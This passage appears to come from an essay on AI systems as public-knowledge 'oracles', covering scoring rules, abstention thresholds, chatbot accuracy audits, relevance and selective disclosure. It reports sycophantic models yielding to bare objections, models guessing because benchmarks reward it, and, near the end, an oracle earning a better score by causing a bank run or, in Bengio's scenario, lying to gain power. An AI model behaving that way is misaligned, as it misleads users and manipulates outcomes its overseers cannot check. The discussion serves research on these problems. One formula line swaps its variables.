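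Forethought doesn't estimate the cost of provenance tracing, but it notes that the fullest coverage would run into cost problems. Its estimate for a related tool, which would flag misleading rhetoric as people read, suggests why. In an hour, a person reads about 30 pages of 20 sentences each. With five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text that developers charge for) per call, the tool would use three million tokens. At late-2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, which is too expensive for one reader but cheap for an article with a million readers.

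### Checking who has been right before

When people have little evidence about a claim, they often judge it by who is making it. Forethought's design for reliability tracking would base that judgment on the speaker's record. A system would collect someone's public statements, take a sample, record the dates and sort the claims into facts, predictions and promises. It would then compare the facts with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what the person did. The reader would get a separate rating for each kind of claim and could see, for example, that a chief executive is reliable about sales but habitually overpromises on new products.

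Checking one claim might take thousands of tokens, and a meaningful record requires between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims. Forethought therefore estimates that assessing one person would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how thorough the analysis is. Few readers would pay hundreds of dollars to look up a columnist, but a newspaper or an investment firm might, and many people could reuse the result.

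The weak point is again ground truth. Forethought suggests that on controversial subjects the system could mark claims as contested or let users name the sources they trust. But if users choose the sources, the rating measures agreement with those sources. Two people with opposing loyalties could look up the same politician and each get a precise score confirming what they already thought.

People would also change their behavior to get better scores. A pundit could build a perfect record by predicting only obvious things, such as a cold winter, or look more reliable by deleting old mistakes. Forethought proposes tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes past ones. It also expects unreliable people to attack the tool, perhaps by building rival ones, and thinks some might sue.

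A source's track record is only a starting point, because a careful scientist can be wrong about something a tabloid gets right. The system should let direct evidence about a claim outweigh the source's reputation, or newcomers with good evidence would be ignored.

### Putting a number on a claim

After weighing the evidence, the system has to settle on a probability, and its developers need a way to score probabilities that doesn't reward exaggeration. The usual choice is the Brier score, where lower is better, as in the ForecastBench results. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For a single claim it is

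score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose the system's real confidence in a claim is q, but it reports p. Its expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a system believes a claim is true with probability p and reports q, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when q equals p. A system that is 70% confident expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50%, and 0.30 if it claims certainty. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting gives the best expected score, as long as the report can't influence the outcome.

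Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions, because a mediocre forecaster with easy questions will beat a good one with hard ones. The scores also barely differ between small probabilities when the event doesn't happen. If the Large Hadron Collider doesn't create a dangerous black hole, a forecaster who gave that a one-in-a-thousand chance scores 0.000001, and one who said one in a billion scores practically zero. The difference in probability would matter greatly to anyone deciding whether to switch the machine on. A logarithmic score separates such forecasts more sharply if the unlikely event occurs, but that doesn't help here because the event would kill everyone who could use the score.

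### When to give no verdict

A reader often wants an answer rather than a number, so the system also needs a rule for when its confidence is too low to give one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest putting the rule in the question itself. The instructions set a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A system with confidence p that answers can expect

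p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) At 70% confidence, answering has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the system should abstain. At 80% the expected value is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, and it should answer.

The choice of threshold makes a large difference. A perfectly calibrated system might judge 1,000 claims, with 98% confidence in its verdict on 100 of them, 92% on 200, 80% on 300 and 60% on the remaining 400.

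| Threshold | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always answer) | 762 | 238 | 0 |
| 75% | 522 | 78 | 400 |
| 90% | 282 | 18 | 700 |
| 95% | 98 | 2 | 900 |

A system that always answers gives the most correct answers, but it also makes 238 errors, and a reader who sees only the verdicts can't tell which ones are wrong. With a 95% confidence threshold, the system makes almost no errors but judges hardly any claims. Better calibration can't remove this trade-off, because the system in the example is already perfectly calibrated. Only more knowledge would help, by moving claims from the 60% group into the 98% group.

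The best threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The woman might accept 75% confidence for a decision about breakfast, while her cardiologist would want more before changing a prescription. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to match the penalty to real harm, which varies with the problem and the user. They argue that almost any threshold works as long as the instructions state it. That is probably right for comparing models, but an oracle for the public would have to choose a default, and most people would never change it.

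Abstaining also has drawbacks. Someone who gets no answer about a disputed vaccine may turn to a source with no threshold for answering. A guide to chatbot errors from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC lists both refusing legitimate news questions and using an over-confident tone as faults. A bare "I don't know" also leaves the reader unsure whether the evidence is balanced or missing. A system could withhold a verdict on COVID-19's origin and still show which evidence made the six Bayesian analyses differ so widely.

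Chatbots now rarely decline to answer. In the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), four AI assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study.

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the tests developers use to compare them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test a guess can raise the score but can't lower it, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know". They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

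Birthdays are hard for language models because they follow no pattern. During pretraining, when a model learns to produce text like its training data, it has no way to tell the right date from 364 wrong ones unless it has seen the date often enough. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, and it doesn't show that false answers are inevitable in a finished product. A simple program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make anything up, but it couldn't help with questions outside its list.

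### What training rewards

After pretraining, developers train a model further to give the answers they want, and much depends on how they identify those answers. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. A rater who can't check an answer has to go by how convincing it seems, and people tend to be convinced by answers that match what they already believe. Training on these preferences can therefore produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

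Researchers can measure sycophancy by changing the user's apparent opinion while keeping the facts the same. Forethought proposes asking a system for a judgement when one answer would flatter the user, then asking again when the opposite answer would. For example, a tester might submit the same egg study first as her own work and later as a rival's, then compare the two assessments.

The climate study tested sycophancy by asking 15 models about common misconceptions, including the claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change, and then disputing their answers. Accuracy didn't change when the researchers introduced themselves as climate scientists or as sceptics. Over several rounds of confident objections, however, it fell by 30–35%, and all 15 models gave way noticeably more often. In most cases where a model changed its answer, it did so after the first objection, which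 said only that the user didn't think the answer was right. Leona Verdadero of UNESCO concluded that AI tends to adapt to users' opinions instead of holding to the facts, according to Omni's *Studie*.

That result is hard to excuse as open-mindedness, because a good adviser changes her mind when given evidence, and a bare objection contains almost none. But a model that never changed its answers would pass this test and still be a bad oracle, so testers should also object to wrong answers and see whether the model corrects them.

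Chatbots don't always give in to users who push false claims. UA.News reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, found that leading chatbots rejected conspiracy theories about vote-rigging even when users insisted. Developers may have trained their models more carefully on elections than on the climate. If so, chatbots might still give in on topics that developers haven't thought to address.

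Where an answer can be checked automatically, developers can reward a system for accuracy instead of relying on people's approval. For example, tests can check a program, and Lean can check a mathematical proof. Developers can repeat these checks millions of times, but only some fields have them.

Some people who discuss AI and public knowledge complain that progress has been lopsided. AI has advanced rapidly in mathematics and code, but a reader still can't give it a paper from an unfamiliar field, ask whether the conclusions are reasonable, and trust the answer. They attribute the difference to feedback that is quick and easy to get. They expect developers to extend the use of such feedback to the hard sciences and technology, while philosophy, long-term strategy and even economics fall behind. They also expect AI to get better at flattery and plausible argument, because people's reactions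 provide quick feedback too.

One reply is that general reasoning should improve anyway. Models are weak at metacognition, which means tracking how well their own thinking is going, and developers are trying several ways to strengthen it. If they succeed, a model might detect when a question is beyond its ability in economics as well as in algebra. This is a reason for hope, but no known measurement settles the matter yet.

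The complaint is a little too strong for some fields. The AI reviewer at the AAAI conference caught most of the correctness errors that researchers planted, though planted errors are probably easier to find than an author's honest mistakes.

Another way to narrow the gap is to give an AI judge a rubric, or list of criteria, for marking answers that no program can verify. Marchal, Chan and colleagues note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that this has let developers train models in fields without automatic checks. But the result can only be as good as the rubric. A nutrition study might meet every criterion by reporting its sample size, accounting for smoking and stating its limits, yet still rely on people's faulty memories of how many eggs they ate.

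Developers might do better to train a system on the parts of the job that have checkable answers. Much of judging an unfamiliar paper is secondary research, such as tracing its sources and finding the best arguments against it. In any field, developers can check whether a cited article contains a given figure. This training would probably improve the system's research before it improved its final verdicts, since a paper can cite everything correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

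### How accurate current systems are

Most audits of chatbots cover news, health and elections, and the older ones tested models that have since been replaced. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of health answers from early 2025. In the EBU and BBC study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

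Tests from 2026 provide more current evidence. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers false claims circulating in the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) and Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) report two election studies by Forum AI, a company that evaluates models. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports an election study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG).

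| Source | Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ Group | Feb 2025 | 5 chatbots, health questions | Half of answers problematic |
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | 4 assistants, 30 core news questions | 45% had a significant issue, 20% a significant accuracy issue |
| NewsGuard | Jan 2026 | 11 chatbots, 10 false claims | Repeated the claim more than 28% of the time |
| Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | 4 chatbots, over 3,100 questions on many topics | Nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error |
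| NPR | Oct 2026 | 7 chatbots, real voters' questions | 5.1% had a clear factual error |
| Infobae | Published Nov 2026 | 8 models, election questions | Nearly 40% had a factual error |

These figures don't form a trend, because the tests differ too much. The two results from autumn 2026 differ almost eightfold, even though they concern the same American elections. IFPG's 5.1% includes only clear errors, and adding misleading claims raises it to 10.9%. The news agency AFP reported Forum AI's 40% without giving the number of questions or the scoring method, as Infobae points out, so readers can't tell from that report how strict the scoring was.

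An average can also hide large differences between products. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors in IFPG's study, and Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one in three voting questions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG ran part of the test through a programming interface. IFPG said it had also tested the ordinary web version and found similar results.

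The broadcasters' 45% also needs careful interpretation. It includes answers with missing or unsupported sources, a problem found in 31% of all answers. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant. The broadcasters also compete with these products for an audience. Their repeat test suggests progress, as the share of BBC-marked answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish replication, presented in January 2026, gave results similar to the international ones.

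Few of these tests compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use. NPR and NewsGuard made that comparison in 2026, using 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026) that six chatbots handled the questions better than four search engines. Huo found in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) that the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test was small, but it shows that a chatbot can have a worrying error rate and still improve on a list of links.

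Users of the social network X often ask its chatbot, Grok, to settle arguments in public. Forum AI's May study found factual errors in almost 52% of Grok's election answers, the worst result of the four chatbots. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, came closer to testing Grok as a fact-checker. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions about claims the reporters were about to check themselves. Grok made mistakes, and other models wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel and accepted a fake council poster as official. Answers on X might be even worse, since people in an argument rarely word their questions neutrally.

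Full Fact later tested whether chatbots answer consistently. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right, and the chatbots resisted entrenched misinformation, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. But the chatbots sounded just as confident when they were wrong. Several models gave the date of England's last major football trophy correctly as 2025 on some days and wrongly as 2022 on others. In mid-September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

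A system could catch some of these errors by answering a question several times and declining to answer when the results differ, a method that Kalai and colleagues mention. This would probably have caught the error about the football trophy. It wouldn't help if a model named the wrong prime minister every time, because correcting that error requires a current source.

These audits mostly count errors rather than measure calibration, because chatbots seldom give probabilities with their answers. The evidence on calibration is older and narrower. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after the later training that made it a useful assistant. The climate study's closest equivalent was a test that asked models how confident scientists are in various findings of the UN's climate panel. The leading models got about 78%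 right and the smallest open ones 47%.

The broadcasters' results also suggest when a system should be more cautious about answering. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll kept changing, while the number of hosts was fixed. A developer could set a higher threshold for answering questions about figures that change quickly, or have the system give the last official count and say when it was released.

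## How a system decides what is relevant

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, the 2012 paper that gave the standard definition of an oracle, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom ask for "informative accuracy, not the strict truth", because a true answer can be unhelpful. If someone asks how many people an earthquake has killed, "nobody knows exactly" and a copy of every hospital's records would both be true replies, but neither would help much.

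An oracle's answer can be true but useless to the person asking. Asked who will win an election, an oracle might list the future positions of atoms. The winner's name might follow from the list, but no voter could work it out. Loaded questions are another problem. If someone asks whether the mayor has stopped taking bribes, and he never took any, "yes" and "no" both suggest that he did. A fair answer has to correct the assumption first. An oracle could also avoid ever being wrong by answering "undetermined" to nearly everything, because hardly any statement about the world is completely certain. A sensible rule for abstaining would prevent that, but it wouldn't prevent true answers that people can't use.

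Suppose a voter asks an oracle who won an election, and it answers with the positions of atoms. A designer might add a second program to translate the answer into plain language. But those positions imply countless facts, including what each candidate ate for breakfast, so the second program must select the one the voter asked for. The designer has only moved the problem of deciding what is relevant from the oracle to the second program. Splitting the work may make each part easier to test, but even if the oracle is strictly truthful, the voter can still get an irrelevant answer if the second program selects the wrong fact.

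### What a good adviser knows

In *Advice from the Oracle*, an essay from the early 1990s, the astronomer Michael Kurtz (2018) describes someone who judges relevance very well. The "Oracle" is a partly imaginary senior scientist of a kind he says every observatory has. One day, people in Kurtz's office were discussing how to measure the brightness of galaxies for a project. The Oracle appeared, said that the amplifier on the new camera chip would do no better than ten electrons of noise per reading, and left. Nobody had asked, but they needed this fact to make a workable plan.

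The typical colour of galaxies mattered more to the plan than the noise did, but both people in the conversation already knew it, so repeating it would have wasted their time. Kurtz concludes that a machine would need to know in detail what each person knows before it could interrupt usefully, and points out that storing this information would make the privacy problem worse.

In another of Kurtz's examples, an astronomer asks how best to survey a certain cluster of galaxies. The adviser replies that another group already has about 300 unpublished measurements of it, so it would be better to choose a different cluster. No fixed rule would produce that reply, because the number of existing measurements that deters a new study changes over time. Kurtz says 30 would have put anyone off ten years earlier, but by the time he wrote, some studies were going ahead despite more than 100.

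He thought machines were far from this kind of judgement. Current language models could probably follow the reasoning, but even a system that had read every published paper would have missed those 300 measurements.

### What a fact is worth

Decision theorists measure the usefulness of a fact by how much it improves a choice. Ronald Howard gave an early account of this in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of finding something out is

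value = expected payoff of choosing after finding out − expected payoff of choosing now

Suppose an action yields +100 if a claim X is true and −100 if it is false, and doing nothing yields 0. X has a 50% chance of being true. Acting now has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Someone who could find out whether X is true would act only if it was, and would expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Learning whether X is true is therefore worth 50. A fact that can't change the choice is worth 0, however well supported it is.

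The value depends on what the reader already believes. If she is 95% sure of X, acting now has an expected payoff of 90 and checking first raises it to 95, so the check is worth 5. If she is certain of X, as the astronomers were about the colour of galaxies, hearing it again is worth nothing. The value also depends on how reliable the report is. A report that is right 80% of the time is worth 30 to someone who starts at 50%, because she gets a favourable report half the time and acting on it has an expected payoff of 60.

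A system can't score facts one at a time, because it would discard facts that are useful only together. Suppose a spare part comes in two equally common versions, and so does the machine it fits. Buying the part pays +100 if the versions match and −100 if they don't. Knowing either version alone is worth 0, but knowing both is worth 50.

The formula also gives odd results for curiosity and public life. A boy who wonders why the dinosaurs died out has no decision to make, so by this measure the answer is worthless to him. A single vote almost never decides an election, so accurate news about the candidates is worth almost nothing to any one voter, even though everybody benefits when voters are well informed. Designers could add a payoff for understanding the world or for being a good citizen, but they would have to decide how large to make it.

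### Whose goals count

Somebody has to supply the payoffs. If one reader loses 100 by acting wrongly and another loses 20, learning about X is worth 50 to the first and 10 to the second, even though they agree about the evidence. Egg producers, a health service and the company running the system would each choose different payoffs, and each could use them to change what a reader sees without altering any facts.

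The reader's own goals are the natural standard for relevance, but she may not have stated them. When someone wants to know the best way to measure the brightness of spiral galaxies, Kurtz's adviser asks what the measurements are for and which galaxies they will cover before recommending a camera chip, a filter and an exposure time. A sorting system could do the same, though few people would answer a questionnaire before every search. The system should ask only when the likely goals call for different answers.

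A reader can also be wrong about what would help her. In the essay, a student asks whether to request five or six nights of telescope time, and his adviser tells him to stop collecting data and write up what he has before he loses his stipend. Kurtz could imagine software giving this answer, but he couldn't imagine ever letting a machine talk to him that way. His reaction seems dated now that people ask chatbots for all kinds of personal advice. But a system that recommends six nights and adds that the student may already have enough data leaves the decision to him, while one that hides the telescope schedule because he ought to be writing does not.

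Goals that change are harder to handle, because facts can change them. A student comparing law schools might read how many hours young lawyers work and decide to become a teacher. That fact wouldn't help her choose a law school, since it applies equally to all of them, but given her new goal it would be the most useful thing she read. A system that served only her stated goal would leave it out, while one that tried to anticipate her later goals would have many opportunities to steer her. A reasonable compromise is for the system to include a few facts that have often changed the minds of people in her position and tell her why it included them.

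Kurtz warned that people lose some control over their lives when a machine decides which information reaches them, even if they still make the final decision. He thought such a system was worth having only if it strengthened people's own decisions more than it replaced them.

### Misleading people with true facts

Even when everyone agrees on the goals, a system can mislead people by choosing which facts to show them. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute's blog compares the mind to a cupboard with room for only a small fraction of all true statements, so whoever fills it can mislead without lying.

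Suppose there are ten true and independent findings about a claim. Six double the odds that the claim is true, and four halve those odds. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all ten should end up at 2⁶ × (1/2)⁴ = 4 to 1, or 80%. If she sees only four findings and takes them for the whole evidence, her conclusion depends on which four someone chose to show her.

| Findings shown | Odds | Probability |
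|---|---|---|
| All ten | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Four favourable | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Four unfavourable | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| Two of each | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Even the balanced selection misleads her, because six of the ten equally strong findings support the claim. Telling her that in one sentence would inform her better than any of these lists of four.

Economists have worked out when a suspicious reader can undo this kind of selection. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who can hide facts about a product but can't lie about it. If buyers assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out, the seller gains nothing by hiding facts. Suppose the reader knows that there are ten findings and that the source wants her to believe the claim. If it shows her four favourable findings, she assumes the other six are unfavourable, and her estimate falls to 20%. The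 source does better to show all six favourable findings. She then assumes the other four are unfavourable, and her estimate is 80%, the same as if she had seen all ten.

For this to work, she has to know how much the source could be leaving out. Six favourable findings justify 98% confidence if there are no others, 80% if there are also four unfavourable ones, and less than 1% if there are fourteen. She also has to know which side the source favours, and most people who use a chatbot don't know whether it favours any side on the question they are asking.

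The source also needs room to show everything that helps its case, and a short summary lacks it. A biased source with space for four findings will show four favourable ones whether four or all ten of its findings are favourable. The reader learns only that at least four of the ten are. That would happen 98% of the time if the claim were true and 44% of the time if it were false, which justifies an estimate of about 69%. Because she suspects the source, she avoids believing 94%, but she still can't tell what the other six findings show.

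People also tend to be less suspicious than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had players decide whether to reveal a secret number to a partner who had to guess it. Players tended to hide low numbers, and their partners guessed too high when they heard nothing.

One-sided summaries can shift opinions even when other search results appear on the same page. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. People's attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect, and moved further when the summary was at the top of the page. The researchers made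 the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment does not measure how slanted real summaries are.

### What AI summaries leave out

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) explains that omissions are hard to catch because, unlike false statements, they leave nothing in the summary to check against the source. The paper proposes an indirect test, in which testers change one fact in the source and measure how much this changes the probability that a model gives to the original summary. In a study of eggs, for instance, they might change "healthy adults" to "adults with diabetes". If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably didn't mention that fact. Someone still has to guess which facts are worth testing.

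In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for broader patterns in what AI search leaves out. They ran 11,000 real Google queries through ordinary search and several AI systems, including AI Overviews, the summaries that Google often puts above its results. They split a sample of the AI answers into individual facts and estimated how many each cited source supported.

In Google's overviews, a cited forum or social media page supported 22 percentage points less of the text than the average source cited beside it. Pages with a negative tone supported 14 points less and government pages 3.5 points less, while Wikipedia supported 5 points more. An overview could therefore cite a forum thread where patients describe a drug's side effects yet use almost nothing from it, making the list of sources look more varied than the answer was.

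Ignoring the forum may have been reasonable, since forum posts are often wrong. Huang and colleagues didn't assess whether the neglected sources deserved more space. Short pages also seemed to be at a large disadvantage, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers measured support another way. Leaving out medical safeguards is harder to defend. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier audit of questions about pregnancy and baby care, which found that Google's overviews rarely included them.

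Expressions of doubt may disappear too. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 60% rarer in Google's overviews than in the answers that GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, gave without searching the web. Words of certainty were also rarer, but by less. Huang and colleagues worry that readers will mistake the lack of hedging for reliability. That would be a serious fault in a system meant to convey how sure it is, but they compared the overviews with another chatbot's answers, not with the overviews' sources. A model that has just looked something up may have less reason to hedge.

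AI search often cites pages from outside the top ordinary results. Fewer than half of the links in Google's overviews also appear in the top ten ordinary results, according to *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025). This can bring in pages that few searchers would have scrolled down to find, but citations still cluster on some sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a Gini index of 0.68 for four AI search tools, where 0 means every site gets an equal share of citations and 1 means one site gets them all. Looking beyond the top results can also bring in worse material. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding that AI-detection software classed about 16% of these tools' cited sources as machine-written, though such software makes mistakes.

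Google also has to decide whether to show an AI overview. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, overviews appeared for 84% of queries about business but only 32% of those about technology or travel. Google says it considers how confident it is in the quality of the response, but it doesn't publish its criteria, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). A user who sees no overview therefore can't tell whether the evidence was poor, the topic was sensitive, or the ordinary results seemed good enough.

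### What people read afterwards

These omissions would matter less if people read the sources, but few do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in an overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. By contrast, 42% of chatbot news users say they always or often click through, although the two studies covered different products and different people.

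Overviews may appear more often on questions that need no further reading. To separate the two explanations, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment on more than 1,000 Americans who had installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every overview and closed the gap, so most of them didn't notice. On searches that would normally produce an overview, this group clicked on 0.61 ordinary results per search, while people who saw the overviews clicked on 0.38, a drop of 38% (39.8% in the researchers' summary for ProMarket).

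After two weeks, people with and without overviews were equally satisfied with the quality of their results and how easily they had found information. Overviews may save less effort than they seem to. People in both groups may also have had no way to judge what they were missing. In a third group, the extension sent every search to Google's conversational AI Mode, and many of these people dropped out or tried to get around it. They apparently didn't want a conversation to replace the list every time.

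### Four ways to choose

Developers need a practical signal of relevance to train a sorting system, and clicks are the easiest to collect. But people click on what catches their eye, so an alarming story about eggs would get many clicks even if it was false. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking, which relied heavily on such reactions, with a list of the latest posts. The ranking promoted angry posts that attacked the other political side, and users didn't prefer the political posts it selected for them. Clicks are an even worse guide for a system that gives answers, because a reader who gets what she needs may click on nothing.

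Developers could instead ask people what they want to see. In the same study, ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, where people hear mostly from their own side. Readers can also check and correct their stated goals. However, a system that relied on those goals would still not have shown young lawyers' working hours to the student who had asked only about law schools.

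A developer could try to fix this by asking readers a month later whether they were glad to have seen each item. This should catch the headlines that people click on and then regret. But readers can judge only what the system showed them, and someone who has come to believe a misleading selection will probably be grateful for it. Satisfaction did not change in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which suggests that such a survey might pick up little. A better method would be for developers to pay a few people to read everything on a question and then choose the twelve items they wish they had seen first. That would be expensive, but developers could train the system on these choices and then use the system for everybody else.

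Fixed rules on coverage apply whatever the reader wants. A rule might require every answer to say how many independent findings point each way, give the best evidence on each side, and state what would change the verdict. Outsiders could check whether the system had followed it. But a crude rule that gave both sides equal space would do harm, because it would make the safety of the Large Hadron Collider look like an open question. To give each side its proper share, the system has to know how strong the evidence is and which reports merely repeat others, so judging relevance well depends on judging truth well.

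A combination of methods is probably best. The reader's stated goals should decide which questions the system covers, and fixed rules should decide how it presents the evidence on each one. Developers could use delayed judgements, preferably from people who have read the whole file, to find out what the system keeps missing. Clicks would be useful mainly for detecting broken links and confusing headlines.

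### Narrowing and chance discovery

A system that learns someone's goals can also narrow what they see. Marchal and colleagues worry that a highly personalised assistant would take people straight to an answer, without the detours that now lead to chance discoveries. It might also judge some information too complex or distressing for a particular user, or mostly show them what fits their existing views. But the researchers also suggest that an assistant could protect people's attention from clickbait and show them things they would never have looked for.

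How much personalisation helps depends largely on what the system adapts to. The woman with high cholesterol benefits if it uses her medical history to put studies of people like her first, but not if it finds her more articles defending eggs because she enjoys them. A system that learns from her past behaviour may not distinguish what she needs from what she likes, because both show up as things she chose to read.

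The best experiment so far found that AI answers widened people's reading. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 readers who searched the *Washington Post*'s website in October and November 2024. Everyone got ordinary results, and a randomly chosen group also got an AI answer above them that cited up to five articles. Among readers who saw at least two articles or answers, those with AI answers spread their attention over the equivalent of 5.55 equally read topics, compared with 4.58 for the others. They gave 36.7% of their attention to the ten most popular topics, compared with 40.7% for the others. Yet the AI group also had more reading in common, as about 55% of them came across at least one of the most widely read topics, compared with 37% of the others.

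For these results, Lee and colleagues counted an AI answer as read whenever it appeared on the screen, and inferred its topics from the articles it cited. When they counted only the articles people opened, individual readers did not cover a significantly wider range of topics with AI answers, and the share who read about the most popular subjects was slightly lower with AI answers (35.1%) than without (36.9%). The study measured topics, not viewpoints, so a reader could have seen more subjects but only one side of each. Every answer drew on the archive of a single newspaper, whose editors had already decided what was worth publishing. The experiment is good evidence that AI answers don't have to narrow what people see, but it didn't test an assistant that has studied one person for years.

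The woman is better off with twelve well-chosen claims and an easy way to see more than with all forty thousand claims in the imaginary egg encyclopedia. Showing everything would avoid narrowing, but it would take 111 hours to read at ten seconds per claim, and she would give up and read whatever came first.

The system could reserve two of those twelve places for chance discoveries, but filling them at random would waste most of them. If 1% of the forty thousand claims would usefully surprise her, two random picks a day would produce one useful surprise about every 50 days. Better candidates would be claims that narrowly missed the cut, or ones that people with different goals had found useful. If the system labeled each with the reason it was included, she could skip them when she was in a hurry.

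## Whether an oracle can be rewarded for accuracy but not for influence

An oracle's answer can sometimes change the fact it describes. This wouldn't happen with a question like whether eggs are harmless, though the answer might change what a woman eats for breakfast. But if a trusted oracle announced that a bank would probably fail, customers might rush to withdraw their money, and the bank might fail only because of this self-fulfilling prediction. Rewarding an oracle simply for being right is therefore risky, because it could earn more reward by giving answers that make the world easier to predict.

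### Two accurate forecasts about one bank

Suppose an oracle is about to publish the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 30%, a few nervous customers withdraw their money and the chance really is 30%. If it publishes 98%, most customers do, and the chance is 98%. Either forecast would be accurate, and a developer who checked the oracle's calibration would find nothing wrong.

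The Brier score rates the two forecasts very differently. When a forecast matches the real probability q, its expected score is q(1 − q), and lower is better:

forecast of 30%: 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

forecast of 98%: 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196

So the oracle can expect a score about ten times better if it causes the run. A weather forecaster, by contrast, has to accept a poor expected score when the chance of rain is 50%, because her forecast doesn't affect the weather.

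If a forecast of 2% would calm the customers and bring the chance down to 2%, the expected score would again be 0.0196. The oracle might save the bank, but it would score just as well by ruining it.

An oracle can be affected without understanding any of this. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so if alarming forecasts about banks keep coming true, the system may produce more of them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, describes a more extreme case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He argues that a very capable system rewarded for all its future predictions might lie now to get more computing power or to make the world simpler, which could include removing people from it.

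### What a better scoring rule can fix

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines the obvious remedy, a different scoring rule. In the paper, a forecast is a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have heard it, as 30% and 98% are for the bank. The paper proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even when exactly one fixed point exists. An oracle might therefore score higher by giving a false answer even when an honest one is available.

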